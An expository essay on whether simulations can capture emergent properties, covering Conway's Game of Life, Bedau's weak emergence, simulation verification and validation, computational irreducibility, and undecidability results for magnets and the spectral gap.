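# Can simulations capture emergent properties, and how would we know if one were missing?

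## What are emergent properties, and what would it take to simulate one?

An emergent property is a property of a whole system that none of its parts has alone and that depends on how the parts interact. One of the simplest examples occurs in the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. Time advances in steps, and at each step the same rule determines every cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive. A living cell stays alive if two or three neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies. Whoever starts a game chooses which cells are alive at first, and the rule alone determines what happens after that.

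A square block of four living cells never changes. Three living cells in a row flip between a horizontal and a vertical bar for ever. But one arrangement of five living cells, the glider, travels. Here it is over four steps, with O for a living cell and a dot for a dead one:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
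O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row have only one living neighbour each, so both die. Two dead cells have exactly three living neighbours each, so both come alive, and the remaining three cells live on. After three more steps, the original shape reappears one cell further down and one cell further to the right, and it keeps moving in that direction until it runs into something.

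No cell has moved, because each cell is a fixed square on the grid that can only switch between alive and dead. Only one of the five cells that make up the glider at step 4 was part of it at step 0. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) used the glider to show how much can change between two levels of description. Nothing moves at the level of cells, while one level up a single object persists, changes shape and heads south-east.

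A cell-by-cell description of the Game of Life is a micro-level description, and one in terms of gliders and blocks is macro-level. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau uses the term "microdynamic" for the rule by which the parts of a system change state from one moment to the next. In the Game of Life, this is Conway's rule of birth and death. Simulating a system means applying its microdynamic repeatedly from some starting arrangement. A computer can do this exactly for the Game of Life. For a storm or a galaxy, the microdynamic is usually a set of equations about quantities that change continuously. The computer has to divide time and space into small steps, so its output only approximates the solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out.

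Emergent properties are common outside games too. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) gives the example of a piece of gold, which is shiny although no single gold atom is. Another example is that graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent, though both consist of carbon atoms and differ only in how those atoms interact. Not every property of a whole is emergent. A flock of a thousand starlings weighs the same as the thousand birds however they interact, but the way the flock turns depends entirely on their interactions. People often include surprise or complexity in the definition of emergence. McKenzie defines it only by the novelty of the property, arguing that nobody has established whether the other features are necessary or sufficient.

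Philosophers distinguish between weak and strong emergence. A weakly emergent property follows from the microdynamic and the conditions on the system, but we can derive it only by simulation (the next section takes up Bedau's full definition). An example is the fate of the R pentomino, another five-cell arrangement in the Game of Life. It throws off debris in all directions, and people have had to run it to learn what becomes of it.

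A strongly emergent property would not follow from the laws of the parts even in principle, so unlimited computing power would not be enough to derive it from them. Philosophers disagree about whether any such property exists, and consciousness is the usual candidate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, weak emergence is compatible with physicalism, the thesis that fundamental physical phenomena wholly determine everything else in nature, and strong emergence is not. A simulation that contains only the laws of the parts could therefore produce a weakly emergent property but not a strongly emergent one.

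### Five questions about a flock

A programmer simulating the Game of Life knows everything about its parts, because Conway's rule defines them completely. Almost no other system offers that certainty. Suppose the programmer instead simulates starlings, giving each bird a rule for matching its speed and heading to those of its neighbours, and the birds drift about the screen without forming a flock. The failure could have several quite different causes, and even if a flock had formed, there would still be something to settle.

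Flocking may not follow from the behaviour of individual birds at all. That would be a fact about starlings, and no work on the program would change it. The question is whether flocking would follow from a complete and correct account of how each bird responds to its neighbours and surroundings. Bedau insists that the answer doesn't depend on what anybody knows, because a property can follow from the parts even if no one has found the derivation or suspects that one exists. In the Game of Life, unlimited growth followed from the rule before anyone had shown that it did. Conway had conjectured that no finite arrangement of living cells could grow without limit, but before the end of 1970, the game's first year, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Bill Gosper found one that grows forever by sending out a new glider every thirty steps.

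Flocking may also follow from real birds but not from simulated ones, because the model has the wrong parts or the wrong interactions between them. The programmer had to decide which features of a bird to include, and might have given each one a position and a velocity but no eyesight, tiredness or fear of falcons. NASA (2024), in its standard for models and simulations, calls this kind of simplification abstraction, and adds that every abstraction carries the assumption that it does not significantly affect the model's intended uses. Every model depends on that assumption because every model leaves something out, but the assumption can easily be false, and even a small omission can remove an emergent property. For example, if Conway's rule counted only the four neighbours that share an edge with a cell and ignored the four diagonal ones, the glider's five living cells would dwindle to three,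 then one, then none, in three steps.

A model with the right parts can still fail to show the property if the run is too small or too short. Three starlings barely form a flock, and a gas needs a great many molecules before it has a definite temperature. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives the relative size of the fluctuations as one over the square root of the number of particles, which is a tenth for a hundred particles and a millionth for a trillion. Length matters as much as size. In Conway's Game of Life, the R pentomino is still growing irregularly after 150 steps and has produced two gliders. It settles down only at step 1,103, with 116 living cells and six gliders moving away across the grid. Someone who stopped at step 150 would have had the right rule and starting cells, but might well have concluded that the growth never ends.

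But a flock may have formed and dissolved unnoticed if the program printed only a table of coordinates or the birds' average speed. Dennett shows how much an observer's ability to see a pattern depends on the form of the data. In one of his examples, a frame of 900 dots makes up five black squares in a row, with some dots flipped at random. Any reader sees the squares at once. If the same dots were converted into a string of hexadecimal digits, the reader would have great trouble telling it from a random string.

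Dennett's larger example is a pattern in the Game of Life that works as a computer and plays chess against itself. It would need on the order of ten trillion cells and, with cells a millimetre wide, would be about three kilometres across. An observer who guessed that it was playing chess could begin to predict its moves, but the dots would mean almost nothing to someone who had no idea such a pattern could exist. Dennett considers the pattern real in both cases, because some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with that description.

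Finally, if the dots do flock and the programmer sees it, one can still ask whether the screen shows flocking or only a picture of flocking. This question hardly arises for a glider in the Game of Life, because the glider is not a copy of anything outside the game. One can still doubt that a glider is an object, since it is only a pattern that passes from cell to cell. Runestone Academy's *Realism*, a textbook section on this kind of grid, points out in reply that hurricanes are also patterns in a changing material, and that the cells in people's bodies change over time too.

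The difficulty is sharper when a simulation models something else, and whether it has a property or only represents it seems to depend on the property. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but Dennett's pattern would be playing real chess, because a game of chess is a sequence of legal moves and the pattern would produce one. Whether simulated flocking is real flocking is perhaps a matter of taste, but the same question about a simulated mind would matter a great deal.

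An answer to one of these questions rarely answers another, and arguments about simulation often go wrong by treating them as one. If no flock appears in a simulation of birds, the programmer must rule out a poor model, a small or short run and a careless observer before concluding that flocking is something over and above the birds. If a flock does appear, it proves less about starlings than it seems to, because different rules for the individual bird can produce flocks that look much alike. The same worry has come up in the social sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how some researchers account for a pattern such as segregation by generating a similar-looking pattern in a simulation. Critics ask how much such a resemblance explains.

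### Errors and omissions

Engineers use two kinds of check to decide how far to trust a simulation. In verification, they check that the program correctly solves the equations or rules its makers intended. In validation, they check the model's results against the real system, for a stated purpose. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes verification as comparing the output with the exact solution of the mathematical model, and validation as comparing it with experimental measurements.

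A computer model of a bridge can do all its arithmetic correctly but use a wind load half of what the site really gets. Verification finds no error, because the program solves its equations correctly. If the deck's sideways sway is proportional to the load, the model predicts half the true sway, and a sensor on the finished bridge will reveal the difference. The engineers can then check the inputs until they find the wrong figure.

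Now suppose that the model has the right wind load and applies it as a fixed sideways push. On some long, flexible bridges, a steady wind can set the deck twisting, because each twist changes how the air presses on the deck, and the changed pressure twists it further. A model with a fixed push cannot produce this motion, which depends on the deck and the air acting on each other. The model may still give correct figures for the weight, the sag under traffic and the sway on an ordinary day, and so pass every check the engineers think to make. Its output includes no figure for twisting that they could compare with a sensor reading. To discover the omission, someone has to think of the twisting and add the interaction that causes it, or see a bridge twist.

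An omission is harder to find than an error, mainly because people can detect a wrong value by measuring the same quantity, but they can't look for a missing property until someone has thought of it or come across it. Verification doesn't help, because it compares the program with the model's own equations, and the property is absent from both. Validation can help only if the measurements happen to reflect the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that observable data are sparse in most cases where people turn to simulation, and that this is often why they do so.

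Some omissions do affect a quantity that people already measure. If the neglected air also slightly alters the sway, the sensor readings will not match the simulation. But a wrong input could produce the same mismatch, so an engineer may remove it by adjusting the wind load or the deck's stiffness without suspecting that the bridge can twist.

The programmer simulating starlings can easily tell if the flock is missing, because everyone has seen one. But nobody has a complete list of the properties of a cell, a climate or a brain, so a simulation of one could lack a property without anyone noticing.

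## If the parts and their interactions are modelled correctly, does the emergent behaviour follow?

For a large class of properties, the emergent behaviour does follow. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "correctly" means. Bedau's 1997 definition of weak emergence, taken term by term, makes both points clear.

Bedau calls a macrostate of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's microdynamic and external conditions, but only by simulation. The system is made of micro-level parts, whose number and identity may change over time, and the state of each part at a given moment is a microstate. A macrostate is a property of the whole that consists entirely of microstates in some arrangement. The interesting macrostates usually average over many parts, as temperature does. The microdynamic is the rule that updates the microstates. It is usually local, so a part's next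 state depends only on the parts near it. The external conditions are everything else that affects the parts. In a closed system without chance, the only external condition is the starting arrangement. In an open system, the external conditions also include whatever enters and leaves, and if the microdynamic involves chance, they include each chance outcome.

Let C₀ be the starting states of all the parts. Applying the microdynamic to C₀, together with any external inputs, gives C₁. Applying it to C₁ gives C₂, and so on up to Cₜ. Each step has only one possible result, because even chance outcomes count as inputs. A macrostate is only an arrangement of microstates, so Cₜ determines whether the system has it at time t. A simulation with the right starting states, microdynamic and external inputs goes through the same series, so at Cₜ it has every macrostate the system has. If a flock of starlings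 at noon consists in the positions and velocities of the birds, then a simulation with every position and velocity right at noon has the flock too.

This guarantee also holds for properties that nobody needs to simulate. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 2002) describes a variant of the Game of Life called Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. From a single living cell, life spreads one cell per step in every direction, so after t steps it fills a square 2t + 1 cells wide. This formula gives the width after a thousand steps, 2,001 cells, without a simulation, whereas there is no such formula for a weakly emergent property.

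The R pentomino is Bedau's main example of this. Here are its five starting cells and the first step:

```
step 0     step 1

. O O      O O O
O O .      O . .
. O .      O O .
```

The middle cell of the R pentomino has four living neighbours and dies, while two dead cells have exactly three and come alive, so the next step has six living cells. Some patterns grow for ever, such as the one that Gosper's team found, and the R pentomino would too if its debris happened to include a copy of that pattern. Nobody knows a way to tell from the five starting cells whether it will, so people had to run the rule as far as step 1,103 to find out. Apart from the departing gliders, everything left by then fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells and either stays as it is or repeats.

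According to Bedau, the need to simulate has nothing to do with human limitations. A calculator of unlimited speed and accuracy would reach step 1,103 sooner than we do, but it would still have to work through every earlier step. He admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino has no shortcut, and that such a proof may not exist. His claim rests on the fact that nobody has found a shortcut.

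### What "correctly" has to cover

The modeller must get the interactions right as well as the parts, and studying the parts separately may not reveal how they interact. In the systems Bedau has in mind, what a part does next depends on its neighbours, so its behaviour alone or in simple surroundings is a poor guide to its behaviour in complicated ones.

An investigator who doesn't know the rule of Conway's Game of Life might try to infer it from experiments with one or two living cells. A single living cell on an empty grid dies at the next step. Two living cells also die, whatever the distance and angle between them, because each has at most one living neighbour, and nothing is born because no dead cell has more than two. After any number of these experiments, the investigator would reasonably conclude that living cells always die at the next step. A simulation based on that conclusion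 would agree with all the data but never produce a glider or even a block. To see a birth, the investigator would have to place three living cells close together.

One could describe this as a mistake about the interactions or as a mistake about the cells. The social scientist Joshua Epstein prefers the second description, in a passage quoted in *Emergence Made Ontological?* (Huneman 2008). He rejects the claim that no description of the individual bee could explain the hive, because a bee's rules for dealing with other bees are part of what makes it a bee, so an adequate description of the bee includes them. If many model bees together don't produce a hive, the modeller hasn't described the bee adequately.

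That is a useful test for a modeller who knows that bees make hives, but it doesn't help with a property that nobody has noticed yet. It also makes the principle very hard to refute, because every missing hive is treated as a fault in the model of the bee rather than as evidence against the idea that hives follow from bees.

The starting arrangement and the outside conditions matter just as much. Without its lowest cell, the R pentomino turns within two steps into a ring of six cells that never changes again. The rule is still exactly right, but the missing cell prevents the 1,103 steps of growth. Outside conditions can be harder to get right because they aren't part of the thing being modelled. If starlings bunch together only when a falcon attacks, a simulation that models the starlings perfectly but leaves out the falcon will not show them bunching.

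Finally, the property must consist wholly of micro-level states. The definition assumes this, so we can't use it to show that any particular property meets this condition. A strongly emergent power would fall outside the guarantee, however good the model of the parts. Bedau leaves open whether consciousness is such a power. He writes that it still resists explanation in terms of its parts, which might be due to our ignorance or to its being strongly emergent.

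### Shortcuts, and processes that have none

The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" for processes whose outcome one cannot find much faster than by running their steps. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) illustrates a shortcut with a single bacterium that divides in two, as do all its descendants, for n generations without any dying. Adding the new bacteria one at a time to find the final number takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions, or more than a million for twenty generations. One could instead start with 1 and double it twenty times, or calculate 2²⁰ by repeated squaring, which takes about half a dozen multiplications and skips most of the generations. The colony's growth is therefore highly reducible. The swing of an ideal pendulum is too, because a formula gives its position at any time, but nobody has such a formula for the ball in a pinball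 machine.

Irreducibility is surprisingly hard to define exactly. The obvious definition, that one can reach step n only by going through all the earlier steps, is too strict because, as Zwirn (2023) points out in *Explaining Emergence*, a program might go through slightly different steps and save no work. Under his formal definition, a process is irreducible if every program that computes its outcome must pass through a series of intermediate results from which one could recover the system's own states with very little extra work.

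Zwirn adds that the best-known candidates had not yet been proved irreducible in this sense. One of them is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a black square and left on a white one, flips the square's colour, and moves forward one square. It wanders with no apparent order for roughly 10,000 steps, then starts building a straight path by repeating the same 104 steps for ever. People know this from simulations, but when Zwirn wrote, nobody had been able to prove that it must happen.

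A process's large-scale behaviour may be predictable even if the process is irreducible in full detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such cases among 256 very simple cellular automata, the family of grid-based systems that includes the Game of Life. Each is a single row of black and white cells, where a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered 0 to 255.

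For each rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and gave each block one coarse colour. They then searched for a second rule that would predict the coarse colours from the earlier coarse colours alone. If f is the original rule, g the coarse rule and P the step from cells to blocks, they required that

P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a))

for every possible starting row a. In words, running the original rule for N steps and then blurring the result must give exactly the same row as blurring the start and running the coarse rule once. They found at least one coarse rule for 240 of the 256 automata. They don't know whether the other 16 have none or whether their computers were too slow to find it.

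Rule 146, for example, produces a texture that looks random, and Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that the rule is irreducible. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. They took blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were. Three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side were black to begin with. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, which makes every black region shrink steadily from both ends. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find the texture after 500 steps is to run rule 146, but a black stretch of 1,000 cells will certainly have gone by then.

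The evidence is weaker for automata that are more likely to be irreducible. Rule 110 can carry out any computation given the right starting row, and Israeli and Goldenfeld count it as irreducible for that reason, although it hasn't been shown to meet Zwirn's stricter definition. It has a coarse description, but a rather uninformative one. The sequence white, black, white, black, white can occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so a description that records only this sequence correctly predicts that it will be absent from every later row.

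Israeli and Goldenfeld grant in their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, that people might call this trivial. They offer a better case, an automaton with fourteen cell states that can imitate every other automaton. Its rule leaves some entries open, and by choosing these suitably, they found a coarse description with only four states. It captures three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the complicated activity around them. They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of how complex a physical system is.

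This is somewhat encouraging for modellers, since a model that omits nearly all the detail may still be exactly right about the large-scale behaviour. But someone who ran rule 128 in place of rule 146 would see black regions shrink and would not see the texture between them. The coarse rule keeps one property of the original and loses others, and its output doesn't show that anything is missing.

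### Objections to the definition

Bedau's definition depends on a distinction between simulation and other ways of deriving a result, but his own example seems to blur it by combining simulation with ordinary mathematics. People who run the R pentomino on an infinite grid don't update every cell. They skip the empty regions because they can prove that a dead cell with only dead neighbours stays dead. A run of 1,103 steps also can't show by itself that the growth has stopped for good, because that claim covers infinitely many further steps. It has to be supplemented by proofs that blocks never change, that a bar of three cells flips for ever, and that the departing gliders will never hit anything.

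A defender can reply that the proof could not begin until somebody had run the pattern and seen which pieces were left. That seems right, but then "only by simulation" has to mean "not without simulation". Real systems add a complication, because their modellers choose what to count as a part and how long a step should last, whereas Conway's rule fixes both.

Bedau concedes that there is no sharp boundary. He describes a range from properties that one could derive without simulation in principle, but not in practice, to properties that would require an infinite simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi doubts that anyone could objectively measure a property's place in this range, because the amount of simulation needed depends on the language used to describe the system and on how one counts the steps.

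Huneman tries to strengthen the definition by treating emergence as a feature of processes. In a row of alternating black and white cells where every cell changes colour at each step, the striped pattern belongs to the whole row. But the process that produces it has an easy shortcut, because you only need to know whether the step number is odd or even. The same stripes could also result from a long process with no shortcut, and Huneman would call them emergent only in that case.

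Huneman argues that the difference doesn't depend on anyone's cleverness, and cites a result by the computer scientists Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about groups of simple automata under a common rule. For one class of rules, a fast method can predict the group's state at a distant time, while for the other, prediction is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for the hardest of those problems, but they haven't proved it, so Huneman's argument depends on an assumption too.

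A problem with defining emergence by the absence of a computational shortcut is that random results can qualify. If a cellular automaton ends in a jumble of cells that nobody could have found without running it, the jumble is weakly emergent by Bedau's definition. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Berenstain proposes a second condition, that the macrostate must have a description shorter than a cell-by-cell list. This is Dennett's test for a real pattern. A glider passes it, but a random jumble fails even if it took just as long to compute. Huneman's remedy is to use programs that filter an automaton's output for regular regions and the moving boundaries between them, and to set aside processes in which the filters find nothing.

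Tabatabaei Ghomi offers the most thorough criticism, denying that irreducibility guarantees either unpredictability or emergence. He examines the main definitions of irreducibility and finds that each rules out only prediction that meets the highest possible standard, such as predicting every case at once, arbitrarily far into the future or with perfect precision. (The next section discusses the first of these, under the name of undecidability.) No science meets such a standard. A weather forecaster who is right about rain most of the time is still predicting the weather, and Israeli and Goldenfeld's results suggest that good predictions of this modest kind may exist for irreducible systems too.

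This leaves Bedau with a dilemma. If he insists on perfect accuracy, every physical system is weakly emergent, because nobody can predict one perfectly without letting it run. If he accepts less, irreducibility no longer rules out a shortcut.

The dilemma is serious for storms and pinball machines, but less so for the R pentomino. Whether that pattern grows for ever is a yes-or-no question about an exactly defined object, so it has no approximate answer. Without running the pattern, one could at best quote odds. Bedau points out that most random arrangements in the Game of Life soon produce a glider, but people discovered this by running a great many of them. Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument concerns whether weak emergence marks a real division in nature. It doesn't weaken the guarantee about correct simulations, which depends on the microdynamic fixing each state and would hold even if every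 process had a shortcut.

### Behaviour that nobody put in

Physicists came across collective behaviour of this kind almost as soon as they had computers. In 1957, Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright, at the Livermore laboratory in California, published a simulation of hard spheres, which are idealised billiard balls that move in straight lines and exert no force except when they collide. The program calculated the next collision, updated the velocities of the two spheres and repeated. Many physicists doubted that a solid could form without attraction between its particles. But when the spheres were packed closely enough, they stayed in a regular lattice, each rattling around its own place, while at lower densities they wandered about as molecules do in a fluid. At densities in between, small systems switched back and forth. Wood and Jacobson, at Los Alamos, found the same transition that year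 with a program that moved the spheres at random instead of following their collisions, so the result was unlikely to be a quirk of one method.

A later example, from biology, is a model by Norman Packard, described by Bedau, in which simple agents search a grid for resources and genes determine how each agent moves in response to what it senses. Bedau and a colleague gave every agent an extra gene for its own mutation rate. No rule set the population's overall rate, and when they shielded the gene from natural selection, the rates drifted randomly. When selection acted on it, the rates tended to fall to between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, and the population became better at gathering resources. At step 333,333 of one run, the researchers scrambled the genes that controlled every agent's movements. Mutation rates shot up while the population learned again from scratch, then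 came back down, as the researchers had roughly predicted but not programmed.

In the earliest of these cases, an expected behaviour failed to appear. At Los Alamos, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam, with Mary Tsingou as their programmer, simulated a chain of up to 64 masses joined by springs, and reported the results in 1955. They made the force of each spring slightly out of proportion to its stretch. They started the chain in a single smooth arch, which put all its energy into its simplest pattern of vibration. With perfectly proportional springs, the energy would have stayed there. They expected the slight disproportion to spread it gradually over all the patterns, much as heat spreads through a solid. Instead, the energy moved into a few other patterns, and then nearly all of it returned to the first.

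The recurrences follow from the springs, not from an error in the program. People first learned of them by computing the motion of every mass. Ten years later, in 1965, Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal explained them with a simpler description, an equation for the large-scale shape of the chain, in which solitary waves pass through one another and keep their form.

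## Can exact rules for the parts leave a property of the whole incalculable?

Exact rules for the parts can leave a property of the whole incalculable if the property concerns an endless future or an infinitely large system. The rules still determine the answer, but no procedure can calculate it for every such system. The proofs all build on a result that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936.

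Some computer programs eventually halt, and others run for ever. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at the first multiple of 7 halts almost at once, while one that searches for an even number ending in 3 never halts. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt. Running the program settles the question only if it halts, because a program still going after a billion steps may be about to stop or may never stop.

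Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (Tachikawa, 2022) gives the proof in a few lines. Suppose a program, Judge, always answers this question correctly. Because a program is a piece of text, it can be given as input to another program or to itself. We could then write a second program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses Judge to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If Judge outputs "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if Judge outputs "runs for ever", Contrary halts. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Judge outputs about it. Judge is therefore wrong about Contrary, which contradicts the assumption that Judge is always right.

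A class of yes-or-no questions like this is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every question about the outputs a program gives for its inputs, except trivial questions that have the same answer for all programs. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it squares its input. Attaching a squaring program to the end of any program P makes a combined program that squares a number only if P halts first. An algorithm that could recognise every squaring program could therefore be used to determine whether any program halts, which Turing had proved impossible.

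These theorems apply to the Game of Life because people can build a working computer out of gliders and other patterns. No algorithm can predict the long-term fate of every starting arrangement. This is a stricter limit than computational irreducibility. Running the R pentomino for 1,103 steps was enough to learn its fate, but for some patterns no number of steps would be enough.

### A magnet that contains a computation

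Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, carried the argument over from programs to a model of matter. The Ising lattice is a standard model of a magnet, a square grid of "spins" that are each either 0 or 1 and interact only with their four nearest neighbours. Its energy is

H = Σ c_xy s_x s_y + Σ M_x s_x

where s_x is the state of the spin at position x, c_xy is the strength of the interaction between neighbours x and y, and M_x is the outside magnetic field at x. The arrangement with the lowest energy is the ground state. Gu and colleagues used periodic lattices, in which the same block of interactions repeats for ever, so that a short description fixes the whole lattice. They asked whether one could calculate the magnetization, the fraction of spins in state 1, from that description.

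Gu and colleagues first encoded logical operations in the ground state. For example, if two neighbouring spins a and b have the energy 2ab − a − b, the energy is −1 when they differ and 0 when they match. In the ground state b is therefore the opposite of a, and the pair works as a NOT gate. They designed blocks of spins for other logical operations, and these blocks can be combined to compute any logical function. A magnetic field sets the input spins along one edge of a block, and in the ground state the spins on the opposite edge hold the output.

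Such blocks can reproduce a cellular automaton that consists of a single row of cells. One kind of block computes the automaton's rule. Others copy each cell's state three times and cross the signals over, because each cell affects itself and both its neighbours. Each layer of blocks holds the row one time step after the layer before it, and a field along the first edge sets the starting row. The static ground state therefore contains the automaton's entire history, with later steps further down the lattice. Some automata of this kind, such as rule 110, can carry out any computation.

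The wiring also contains spins, which would obscure the cells' effect on the magnetization. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues replaced the copying blocks with large "magnifier" blocks, which make the same copies but fill up with 1s if the cell is alive and with 0s if it is dead. When the magnifiers are big enough, they outweigh everything else, and the magnetization shows what fraction of the automaton's cells are alive, averaged over all time. That fraction can depend on the output of the computation, since one result may send out gliders that set off unlimited growth and another may not. No algorithm can calculate the magnetization of every such lattice, because it could then be used to solve problems that have been proved undecidable.

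The correlation length, which measures how far apart two spins can be and still be related, is also undecidable, because knowing it would reveal whether the automaton's living cells eventually die out. These results hold at absolute zero. Gu and colleagues expected them to extend to higher temperatures but did not prove it.

### A gap that can open at any size

A more famous theorem concerns the spectral gap of quantum matter, which is the difference between a system's lowest possible energy and the next lowest. The gap determines much of how a material behaves near absolute zero, and certain phase transitions occur where it vanishes. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can tell from the interactions between particles whether a system has a gap.

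Cubitt and colleagues assumed a square lattice of particles, each with a fixed, finite number of states and interacting only with its immediate neighbours, with the same interactions everywhere. They asked whether such a system is gapped or gapless as the lattice grows without limit. A system is gapped if it has a single lowest-energy state and the gap between that energy and the next stays above some fixed positive amount once the lattice is large enough. It is gapless if, in the limit, the possible energies form a continuous band starting at the lowest. For every whole number n, they constructed interactions that give a gap of at least 1 if a certain program halts on input n, and a gapless system if it doesn't.

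As in the Ising magnet, the ground state contains the record of a computation, and a computation that halts adds a little energy. A single computation adds too little to matter in a large lattice, so Cubitt and colleagues used a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains ever larger squares. The same computation runs along one edge of every square and can finish only if that edge is long enough. If the computation halts, the number of squares in which it finishes grows with the area of the lattice, and so does the energy they add.

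The last step turns this energy into a gap. Cubitt and colleagues attached a continuous band of energies to the lattice and added one separate state with zero energy. If the program halts, the energy from the previous step raises the band and leaves the separate state alone at the bottom, with a gap above it. If the program never halts, the band stays at the bottom and there is no gap.

Physicists usually study large systems by simulating small ones of increasing size and extrapolating. That method fails for these lattices. A lattice can look gapless at every size up to some threshold, where a gap of 1 appears because the squares have become large enough for the program to finish. No algorithm can compute the threshold from the interactions, so someone could simulate the exact rules without error on every lattice that fits in a computer and still be wrong about a larger one.

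In 2020, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and two colleagues proved a similar theorem for one-dimensional chains of particles. *Undecidable quantum storage* (2026) shows that no algorithm can determine from the noise rate whether a fixed circuit will keep what it stores.

### Infinite lattices and real magnets

Real magnets are finite, and for any finite Ising lattice a computer could in principle check every arrangement of the spins and pick the one with the lowest energy. Nothing about such a lattice is undecidable. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists consider finite systems computable, but they reply that physicists understand real materials through ideas such as phase transitions, which apply strictly only to infinite systems. This is a reasonable point about explanation, but it gives no reason to expect that an exact simulation of a real magnet would have the wrong magnetization.

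The theorems also concern whole classes of systems. For any single lattice, some algorithm gives the right answer, because either a program that just prints "gapped" or one that just prints "gapless" is correct. But we may not know which, and for some lattices nobody could prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics. Tachikawa describes a program that works through all possible proofs from those axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never halts, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel nobody can prove from the axioms that they are consistent. A lattice built to encode this program would then be gapless, but nobody could prove that from the axioms either. Cubitt and colleagues cannot say whether any of the open questions about gaps that physicists care about is also impossible to settle from the axioms.

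Gu and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that any law governing such a macro-level property must be logically independent of the interactions between the parts. Their own proof counts against this, because it depends on the interactions and the field fixing the ground state, which in turn fixes the magnetization. The theorem rules out only a general method for calculating the magnetization from the interactions and the field.

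The theorems also assume that the interactions have exact values, which they don't in any real material. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, examined the one-dimensional theorem, where marker states divide the chain into segments. The markers lower the energy by an amount that shrinks very quickly as the segments get longer. If each marker also adds some energy, however little, the increase exceeds the reduction beyond a certain length. Programs that need more room than that to halt then have no effect, so checking chains up to that length settles whether there is a spectral gap. It is unclear whether the two-dimensional theorem is as fragile, because it depends on a rigid pattern of tiles instead of a finely balanced marker.

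Scientists run into intractability much more often than undecidability. A problem is intractable if an algorithm for it exists but would take more time or memory than anyone has. Tachikawa raises this in reply to critics who dismiss the spectral gap theorem because finite systems are computable. A complete description of the quantum state of 40 particles with two states each takes 2⁴⁰ numbers, or about a trillion. For 300 particles, it takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists can sometimes get around this, and they have methods that work extremely well for many one-dimensional chains. But when a simulation of a real material leaves out something important, it is usually because the full calculation was too big.

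### Arguments for strong emergence

Some writers have taken the difficulty of calculating a property as evidence that it is strongly emergent. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, ran the Game of Life 3,030 times from random starting arrangements, for 5,000 steps each, on a 201-by-201 grid. About 2.9 per cent of the cells were usually alive at the end, whether 7 per cent or 70 per cent were alive at the start. Models that Schmickl derived from the game's rules, without running the game, failed to predict this.

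Such a model fails because living cells are far from independent of one another: they gather into blocks, gliders and other patterns. If every cell were alive or dead independently of the others, a fraction p of living cells would become 28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p) at the next step, and the living fraction would settle at about 37 per cent. Schmickl suggests that the long-run density is strongly emergent, but it is weakly emergent by Bedau's definition because the runs produced it from Conway's rule alone.

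Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes (2025) make a more ambitious argument in *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*. They assume that the universe is a computer, or runs on one, that can perform only a finite number of steps in its lifetime and receives no outside input except randomness. Some programs halt only after more steps than that, so nobody inside the universe could run them long enough to see them halt.

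The answer might still be checkable. A 2021 theorem, MIP* = RE, concerns a questioner and several untrustworthy informants who have unlimited computing power and share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate with each other. If a program halts, the informants can convince the questioner of this beyond reasonable doubt, in a time that doesn't depend on how long the program runs. Murialdo and colleagues imagine a robot that questions the informants and moves only if they pass the test. Its movement would then seem to depend on a fact that the universe could not have computed from its parts, which the researchers call "ethereal information".

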